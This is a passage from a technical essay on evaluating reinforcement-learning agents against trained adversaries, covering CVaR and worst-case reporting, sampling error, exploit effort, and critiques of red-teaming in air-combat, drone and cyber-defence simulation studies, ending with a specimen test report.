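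Bugs can also weaken a search. Andam and colleagues found one in the published code for SA-Reg, which searches during training for the change in sensor readings that most alters the agent's actions. The search starts where the gradient is zero, so it needs random noise to move away from that point. The bug made the search's steps far too small early in training. Most later code in the field was built on this code and inherited the bug. Running the search on a case with a known answer could have revealed the problem.

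The numbers from this study don't carry over to a test with opposing players. Nothing suggests that 2,328 attackers would be enough in a combat simulation, or that the best settings would overlap to the same degree. Opposing players are also probably harder to train, because they may learn only at the end whether they won, while SA-RL and PA-AD attackers get feedback at every step through changes in the agent's reward. A tester therefore has at least as much reason to tune the attack separately for each system and to try more than one type of attack.

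The two kinds of attack can also overlap. In *Adversarial Policies*, the attackers are opposing players that cannot tamper with the other robot's sensors. In two of the games, the attacker never stands up, and it wins by moving its body into positions that make the other robot act badly when it sees them. An enemy drone could mislead blue in the same way without access to blue's electronics.

### Averaging over the worst attackers

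Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest score or the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) instead of the mean. CVaR at level α is the average score over the most damaging fraction α of attackers. With 100 attackers and α = 0.10, it is the average over the ten most damaging.

Suppose a tester runs the same 100 attackers against two systems, X and Y. Against X, one attacker succeeds 50% of the time and the other 99 succeed 5% of the time. Against Y, ten attackers succeed 40% of the time and the other 90 succeed 5% of the time.

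| System | Mean over all attackers | CVaR, worst 10% | Worst attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5.5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| Y | 8.5% | 40% | 40% |

If an enemy can search for the best attack, X is the more dangerous system to rely on, and the right figure to report is the highest gain by any attacker. That figure is also the tightest lower bound on what a best response would gain. CVaR averages the gains of several attackers, and that average can't exceed the highest gain among them, so CVaR is also a valid lower bound, but a looser one.

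CVaR is more useful than the single worst result if the enemy has to choose an attack without knowing which one works, because it reflects how common the dangerous attacks are. It is also better for comparing training methods, because an average over dozens of attackers is more stable than the single worst result, which may depend on one unusual training run that would not recur.

The choice of α can change the ranking. In the Walker2d test, Advis did better than SA-Reg when α was at most 0.02 (about 47 of the 2,328 attackers), but SA-Reg did better when α was higher. Andam and colleagues advise a small α for systems where even rare failures are unacceptable.

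CVaR also depends on how many weak attackers the tester includes. If the tester adds 900 attackers that each succeed 5% of the time against Y, the most successful 10% consists of 100 attackers, only ten of which are dangerous. The CVaR falls from 40% to 8.5%, although Y is as vulnerable as before. The highest success rate of any attacker stays at 40%. A tester who reports CVaR should use the same set of attackers for every system and describe how they chose it.

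Papers differ in what they average over when they calculate CVaR. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents a software library for testing agents against changes to their sensor readings. The library calculates CVaR over episodes, so it measures how bad the worst engagements are, whereas Andam and colleagues calculate it over attackers. Its attacks are also fixed calculations on the agent's network, with no attacker to train.

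### Sampling error and lucky winners

If an attacker's true success rate is p, the probability that it fails in all of 300 episodes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.01, so a tester who sees no successes in 300 episodes can be 95% confident that this attacker succeeds less than about 1% of the time. For n episodes without a success, the upper limit on the success rate is approximately 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 episodes.

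The limit applies only to that attacker and to the mix of starting conditions in the test. Another attacker might succeed every time, as one did against the patched KataGo.

If a tester calculates a limit for each of 1,000 attackers, each with 95% confidence, up to 50 of those limits could be expected to be wrong. To have 95% confidence that all 1,000 hold at once, the tester has to raise the limit after 300 episodes without a success from 1% to 3.2%.

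A large set of attackers also produces lucky winners. If 1,000 attackers each have a true success rate of 10% and are tested over 100 episodes, they will average ten successes, with a standard deviation of three. The best of them will score about 20% by luck. The usual 95% interval around that score runs from about 12% to 28% and excludes the true rate, because the formula doesn't account for the tester having picked the highest of 1,000 results. CVaR is also too high here, though by less, since the best 5% of these attackers would average about 17%.

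The tester can correct for this by running the winner again on new episodes. Over 1,000 of them, its score would probably be between 8% and 12%. The tester should report only this second result, because combining it with the first would bring back some of the luck.

A tester who retests only the top scorer can miss a better attacker. Suppose that one of the 1,000 attackers has a true success rate of 15% and the others 10%. The better one will average 15 successes in 100 episodes, but about 73 of the others will score at least 15 by luck, so the top scorer will probably be one of the weaker attackers. If the tester keeps the top 100, the better one has a somewhat better than even chance of being included. The tester can then run those 100 for longer, choose the best, and measure it on a third set of episodes.

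### Effort to first exploit

Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how much training an attacker needs to find an exploit. This can distinguish between systems when the attacker's gain doesn't. If attackers eventually beat two systems almost every time, but needed a day of training for one and a year for the other, the second is harder to exploit in a way that may matter in practice.

The result depends heavily on the attacker's algorithm. In the earlier example, the attacker had to pick the right one of four options ten times in a row. An attacker that gets feedback only at the end needs about a million random attempts on average. One that gets feedback after every choice needs about four attempts per choice, or 40 in total. The measured effort differs by a factor of about 26,000 for the same weakness.

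The effort one attacker needed is therefore only an upper limit on the minimum effort required. A better algorithm, or a person with a good idea, might find the same exploit much sooner. An exploit also becomes much easier to use once somebody has found it, as a Go expert showed by learning the main attack on KataGo.

Even with the same algorithm, effort varies widely between runs. If an attacker has the same small chance of success in every episode and needs a million episodes on average, one run in ten will succeed within about 105,000 episodes and another one in ten will take more than 2.3 million. Two equally robust systems could easily differ by a factor of 20 if each is tested only once, so a comparison needs many runs per system.

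Some runs may use the whole budget without finding an exploit. Leaving them out, or counting them as if they had succeeded at the end, makes the system look easier to exploit than it is. If only three of ten runs succeed within a budget of 100 GPU-days, the tester should report that result and state that the median effort for this algorithm is more than 100 GPU-days.

The tester also has to decide what counts as an exploit. A single win may be luck, particularly in a game that involves chance. It is better to count the first saved version of the attacker whose gain on fresh episodes exceeds a level the tester set in advance, such as the game value plus 0.1.

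The right unit of effort depends on the enemy's access to the system. An enemy who has captured a copy and can simulate it is limited mainly by computing time. If the enemy can learn only from real engagements, the number of engagements matters more, and an attack that takes a million practice episodes to learn may be impractical. Reporting both figures lets the reader judge either case.

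## Measuring red teams in combat simulations

Researchers who train software for simulated combat usually want a good player, so they report how often it beats the opponents they have. A developer may later offer that win rate as evidence that the system is robust. Only one of the four studies below also trained new attackers against the finished system.

In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained teams of fighter aircraft for close-range gun fights. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2026) presents ACE-MAPPO, a method for training pairs of aircraft that fire missiles from beyond visual range. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and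 Bronz (2026) trained three drones with nets to catch a fourth. In *Competitive Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, a thesis from the Royal Military College of Canada, McDonald (2023) trained both the attacker and the defender of a small computer network.

| Study | Opponents in the final test | Games | Result | Fresh attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selmonaj and colleagues | Teams that choose at random among the study's own flying policies | 1,000 per team size | Wins 83% to 90% | None reported |
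| Li and colleagues (ACE-MAPPO) | Agents from four other training methods | 1,000 per opponent | Ahead of all four | None reported |
| Gavin and Bronz | Five evaders, four of them learned | 10,000 per pairing | Catches 77% to 93% | None reported |
| McDonald | A pool of learned attackers, then new ones | 50 per pool member, 1,000 for the best new attacker | Concedes about 5.4 points at worst | Four |

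### Opponents from the same training

In Selmonaj and colleagues' system, each aircraft has three flying policies (engage, attack and defend), and a "commander" network chooses among them. The flying policies went through league training, but the commander's opponents in the final test had no commander. They chose among the same flying policies at random, with fixed probabilities of 70% for attack, 20% for engage and 10% for defend. The 90% win rate in three-against-three fights therefore measures how much better the commander's choices are than random ones with those probabilities. The team could also have been frozen and tested against a fresh attacker, an enemy commander trained against it. Training a commander took up to about 30 hours on a 32-core machine, so this test would have been feasible.

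ACE-MAPPO trains against a pool of up to 50 opponents, moving from easy ones to hard ones. It rates each opponent by its win rate against one fixed rule-based policy. The best attack on another system can score poorly against that policy, as with the stand-in defenders who all covered route 3. When the pool is full, the method first drops opponents whose rating is far from that of the policy in training, so it could discard the attacker that is best against the other system.

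The four rival methods in the ACE-MAPPO tournament trained against the same graded opponents, and none trained against ACE-MAPPO itself. The paper's own measure, win rate, may also mislead. A version trained only against opponents of fixed difficulty reached a high win rate, which the researchers attribute mainly to overfitting to a single strategy.

Gavin and Bronz provide much better data, a full cross-play table of seven pursuer teams against five evaders. With 10,000 episodes in each cell, the margin of error is at most one percentage point. The rankings of some pursuer teams clearly reverse depending on the evader. Pursuers trained by ordinary self-play caught a scripted evader 69% of the time, compared with 59% for a team that trained on past opponents but could only give velocity commands. The velocity team did better against an evader trained on scripted pursuers, catching it 71%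 of the time compared with 63% for the self-play team. The final pursuers, which trained on past opponents and controlled thrust and rotation directly, had the highest catch rate against every evader.

The final pursuers caught the evader that had trained alongside them 88% of the time. That evader had learned to escape a changing series of pursuers, while a fresh evader could spend all its training against the final team. Gavin and Bronz trained both sides in about five and a half hours on one desktop with a single graphics card, so training a fresh evader would probably have taken only a few more hours.

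### Fresh attackers in a cyber-defence study

McDonald's game lasts 12 turns. Red tries to work its way through users' machines to an operations server, and blue can wipe and restore any machine. Red scores points for the machines it controls, plus a point each time blue restores one, because restoring a machine disrupts the network's ordinary users. Blue tries to keep red's score low.

The game contains a cycle. Once red has broken into the server, it can try to gain full control, which is worth two points, or break in again. The players choose at the same time, but blue's action takes effect first. If red always tries for full control, blue learns to restore the server at once, and red wastes its turn. Red then learns to break in again every turn, which forces blue to keep restoring the server, at a penalty each time. If blue stops restoring, red does better by trying for full control again.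 As in the three-route game, a player has to randomize to avoid being exploited.

McDonald trained 100 generations of each side with fictitious play. To measure exploitability, he recorded each defender's worst average score against the pool of attackers and subtracted the best defender's worst score. The best defender, which conceded 5.39 points, has an exploitability of zero by definition. This measure can show that defenders improve during training, but not how far the best one is from an equilibrium policy.

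He then froze the best defender and trained four new attackers against it, each for about half a million games. The best of them scored 5.36 during training and 5.38 over 1,000 further games. The training score is 0.03 below the pool's 5.39, although the thesis describes it as 0.03 above. The new attackers therefore found no worse weakness in the defender than the pool had, which is better evidence of its strength than a win rate against old opponents. But they used the same algorithm and settings as the pool, so they could have missed the same weaknesses.

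Other figures in the thesis reveal a weakness that these attackers could not show. McDonald also froze the best red agent and trained new defenders against it. One of them held it to 4.02 points over 1,000 games. NashConv, the sum of the two sides' exploitabilities, is therefore at least

5.38 − 4.02 = 1.36 points

because better opponents could only widen the difference. At an equilibrium the two figures would be equal. The thesis treats the difference as expected and calls both agents accurate approximations of optimal play, but at least one of them must be exploitable by 0.68 points or more. The figures don't show which one. The agents act on a summary of what they have observed, so perhaps no agent of this kind could close the whole gap, but a real enemy would not share that limitation.

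### What the AlphaDogfight Trials established

The best-known contest in this field is DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020, in which eight companies and institutes built programs to fly a simulated F-16 in close combat. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest from the perspective of its organisers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The laboratory wrote practice opponents, ranging from an aircraft flying straight and level to an agent trained by self-play, and gave them to the teams before the first event. At the finals, the programs played the laboratory's agents on the first day and one another on the second, and the top four went on to a knockout round.

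Heron Systems won the final against Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Its program then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who flew in a virtual-reality cockpit. *AI Versus Ace* reports that the rules did not let the programs learn during the tournament, so Heron's program was frozen, as this method requires.

These results come from few fights. If the final consisted of 20 independent fights, 16 wins are consistent with a long-run win rate from about 56% to 94%. Five wins out of five show, with 95% confidence, only that the program would beat this pilot more than 55% of the time under the same conditions.

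Nobody reported training a specialist attacker against Heron's frozen program. The human pilot came closest to being one, because he could adapt between fights. In the fifth fight he survived the first passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight, but he still lost. A pilot with a copy of the program and a month to practise might have done better, like the Go expert who learned to beat KataGo without computer help.

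DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) states that the trials aimed to earn pilots' respect by showing that a program can quickly learn basic fighter manoeuvres and use them in a simulated dogfight. The programme manager said that the program had beaten the pilot "in this limited environment". DeMay and colleagues note that the winning agents had unrealistic advantages, such as perfect information about the state of the fight. The trials met their stated goal but did not establish how exploitable the winner was.

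The next stage used real aircraft. According to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), algorithms flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in combat manoeuvres against an F-16 with a human pilot. An officer quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) said the crews began with defensive manoeuvres, then progressed to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other.

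Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Officials declined to say how often the X-62A had won and said the purpose was to show that they could test such agents safely in the air. Even a published win rate would have been hard to interpret, because more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changed over the programme, according to DefenseScoop. A measurement of exploitability applies to one frozen version, so the tester has to repeat at least part of the attack after any change that affects blue's behaviour.

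### Which attacks the simulation allows

Even a perfect search finds only the best attack the simulation permits. ACE-MAPPO gives each aircraft ten commands, such as "climb", "launch missile" or a turn of 30° or 60°. An enemy limited to the same commands can't discover a weakness to a 45° turn or any other manoeuvre missing from the list.

The drone study shows how large the effect can be. Pursuers that could only give velocity commands caught an evader with the same limitation 67% of the time, but caught an evader with direct control of thrust and rotation only 18% of the time. A tester who gave the evader the same controls as the pursuers would have missed most of this weakness.

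A simulation can also restrict red through what it shows blue. In McDonald's simulation, blue automatically receives an alert whenever red scans a machine for open ports or exploits a vulnerable service. For the trained defender, examining a machine was never worth a turn, because the automatic alerts gave it enough information. No amount of training in this simulation could produce an intruder that breaks in without raising an alert.

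### What each side knows

Gavin and Bronz give every drone the exact positions and velocities of the others and leave detection and tracking for later work. This information helps the pursuers find the evader but also helps the evader dodge, so we can't tell from the catch rate alone whether realistic sensors would raise or lower it.

Red's knowledge during an engagement is also separate from what it could learn beforehand. A real intruder might see blue's drones only at short range but have practised for months against a captured copy. To represent that intruder, the tester should limit what red observes in each episode but allow it as many training episodes as the intruder could run.

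### Winning, crashing and provoking an unsafe act

The payoff decides which weaknesses the attacker has a reason to look for. An agent's taste for risk depends on it too. A Heron engineer told Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* that the company's agent put equal emphasis on damaging its opponent and on limiting its own risk, and would therefore accept a 51% chance of a kill as the aircraft met head-on. Suppose that a kill is worth 1 point, a loss costs c points, and breaking off is worth 0. Attacking with a chance p of winning is worthwhile if

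p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

If c is 1, the threshold is 50%. If losing an aircraft and its pilot is three times as bad as a kill is good, c is 3 and the threshold is 75%. An agent trained for that payoff would decline many of the attacks that Heron's agent accepted. An opponent trained with the wrong value of c can be far bolder or more cautious than the enemy it represents.

In the drone study, the evader lost 30 points for a crash and 10 for being captured. Ignoring the small reward for each moment of survival, an escape certain to avoid capture was worth trying only if the risk of crashing was below one in three. These penalties suit an owner who wants the drone back, but an enemy sending a cheap drone on a one-way mission would accept much more risk.

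The choice of payoff changes which evader looks hardest to stop. The table shows the final pursuers' results against all five evaders, as percentages of episodes.

| Evader | Caught | Crashed alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 88.1 | 4.9 | 93.0 |
| Trained against scripted pursuers | 91.3 | 0.0 | 91.3 |
| Trained by self-play | 93.3 | 0.0 | 93.3 |
| Trained on past opponents, velocity commands | 76.9 | 14.3 | 91.2 |
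| Trained on past opponents, direct control | 88.4 | 0.3 | 88.7 |

If only captures count as success, the evader with velocity commands is the hardest to stop, by more than 11 points. The evader with direct control is the hardest if crashes also count, as they would when the defenders need only keep the intruder from its target. Over a crowd, counting only captures would be the right measure, because the nets may be there to prevent a drone from falling.

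Gavin and Bronz gave neither side a reward when its opponent crashed, because they wanted to train pursuit and evasion. To find out whether an intruder could make the pursuers fly into each other, a tester would need to reward the intruder when they do.

A red team trained to win may likewise never discover that blue can be provoked into an unsafe or escalatory act, such as shooting at an airliner or firing first in a standoff. Suppose red has two tactics. A direct attack succeeds 40% of the time and never provokes blue into firing on an airliner. Flying close to an airliner's route succeeds only 5% of the time, but blue fires on the airliner in 20% of engagements. A red team trained to win learns the direct attack, so the test records no unsafe acts.

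Adding the unsafe act to red's payoff may not solve the problem. If a successful attack is worth 1 and an unsafe act is worth w, the direct attack scores 0.40 on average and the airliner tactic scores 0.05 + 0.20w. Red prefers the airliner tactic only if w is more than 1.75, so with equal weights it would still learn the direct attack. The tester should train a separate red team whose only goal is to provoke the unsafe act, and report the two gains separately. The simulation must also contain the airliner and record what blue fires at, or the second red team cannot learn to provoke the unsafe act.

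### Weaknesses of the system and flaws of the simulator

A high gain may also come from the simulation itself. In early training, the drone study's evader learned to fly close to the arena's walls, because the pursuers avoided crossing them. Gavin and Bronz then penalized only the evader for approaching the walls and confined it to a central box with about 5% of the arena's volume. The pursuers learned to exploit this new boundary by pushing the evader towards the edges of the box and catching it as it turned back. Those edges exist only in the reward function, and a real intruder would fly straight through them, so the 88% catch rate partly reflects the box.

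In the gun fights of Selmonaj and colleagues, an aircraft inside the enemy's firing zone, which is 8° wide and reaches 3.5 kilometres, has an 80% chance of being destroyed at each simulation step. Its chance of surviving three steps there is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If each step lasts 0.01 seconds, the figure the paper gives for the flight model, an attacker could win by sweeping its nose across the target for 0.03 seconds. McDonald's cycle depends on a similar detail, the rule that blue's action takes effect before red's when both act in the same turn.

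To separate the two kinds of weakness, the tester can change details of the simulation that should not matter and run the same attack again. In the gun fights, the tester could shorten the time step or lower the chance of destruction per step. In the network, the tester could choose at random whose action takes effect first. If the attack still works, the weakness is probably in blue. If it stops working, the tester should retrain the attacker under the new rules before blaming the simulator, because the old attacker may have relied on precise timing.

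A second simulator or a physical test provides a stronger check. After early flights of the X-62A, DARPA (2023) reported some differences from the simulated results, which it said were expected. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that flying the agents after training them in simulation was critical to validate such differences. A few flights can't repeat a search through millions of episodes, but they can test whether the best attack from that search works on a real aircraft.

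A flawed simulator can hide real weaknesses as well as create false ones. The drone arena has no obstacles, so an evader can't learn to lead the pursuers into a tree. Hidden weaknesses are harder to notice than false ones because a failed attack leaves no recording of a suspicious success to examine.

### Why simulation gives no upper limit

Suppose that for every attack in the simulation, the simulated gain is within δ of the real one. If the best simulated attack gains G, and a real enemy can carry it out, then

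best real gain ≥ G − δ

The enemy can use that attack or a better one. No similar formula gives an upper limit on the best real gain, even if the tester computes an exact best response, because the enemy may have attacks that the simulation lacks.

In the three-route game, the best response gains 0.74. If the site also has a tunnel that neither the defender nor the simulation accounts for, an attack through it meets no cover and succeeds 80% of the time. An unknown jammer, a faster drone or a new way to deceive a sensor would have the same effect. Testers can add a wider range of equipment to the simulation, but an upper limit would still apply only to the equipment they thought of.

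If a contract or regulation requires only tests against "adaptive adversaries", a learner that adapts badly would satisfy it. To be informative, the requirement would also have to specify the attacks, the access, the training effort and a check of the red team's strength.

### A specimen report

The example below shows what such a report could contain for the three-route defender. All the measurements are invented but consistent with the defender's coverage of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

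| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System under test | Three-route defender, one frozen version that chooses its route at random as it would in use |
| Payoff | 1 if the attack reaches the site, 0 if not; unsafe acts not tested |
| Attack set | One attack per engagement, on route 1, 2 or 3; no decoys and no simultaneous attacks |
| Access | Attackers see the result of each engagement but not blue's coverage; they can practise against a copy |
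| Training budget | 2,000 engagements per attacker, 24,000 in total |
| Number of attackers | 12, from two learning methods with six random seeds each |
| Calibration | 30 altered defenders, each with coverage of 0.1 on one randomly chosen route; the red team found that route all 30 times |
| Choice of attacker | Highest score over 400 engagements: always attack route 3, 0.77 |
| Best retested gain | 0.733 over 2,000 fresh engagements, 95% interval 0.714 to 0.752 |
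| Tail measure | Average over the three most successful attackers, retested: 0.731 |
| Game value | 0.60, calculated exactly |
| Simulator check | Same attack repeated in a second, independently written simulation; result within the margin of error |

These entries indicate that an enemy who can practise against a copy can reach the site in at least about 71% of attacks. Subtracting the game value gives an exploitability of at least 0.11. The tail measure is close to the best gain, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky training run.

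The calibration result shows, with 95% confidence, that the red team misses at most about one in ten weaknesses of the planted kind. A much better attack within the same attack set is therefore unlikely, but still possible. Here the tester could try all three routes and get the exact figure of 0.74, but a realistic simulation has too many possible attacks to try them all. The report doesn't support any conclusion about decoys, simultaneous attacks, unsafe acts or later versions of the defender.

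Suppose instead that the red team had found the planted route in only 12 of the 30 altered defenders, and that its best attacker against blue always took route 2 and gained 0.62 in the retest. The 95% interval would run from about 0.60 to 0.64, so the result would not clearly exceed the game value. A summary that gave only the gain would make this defender look almost ideal. Including the calibration entry would show that the red team misses most weaknesses of this kind, so the only supported conclusion would be that the test had failed to find a weakness.
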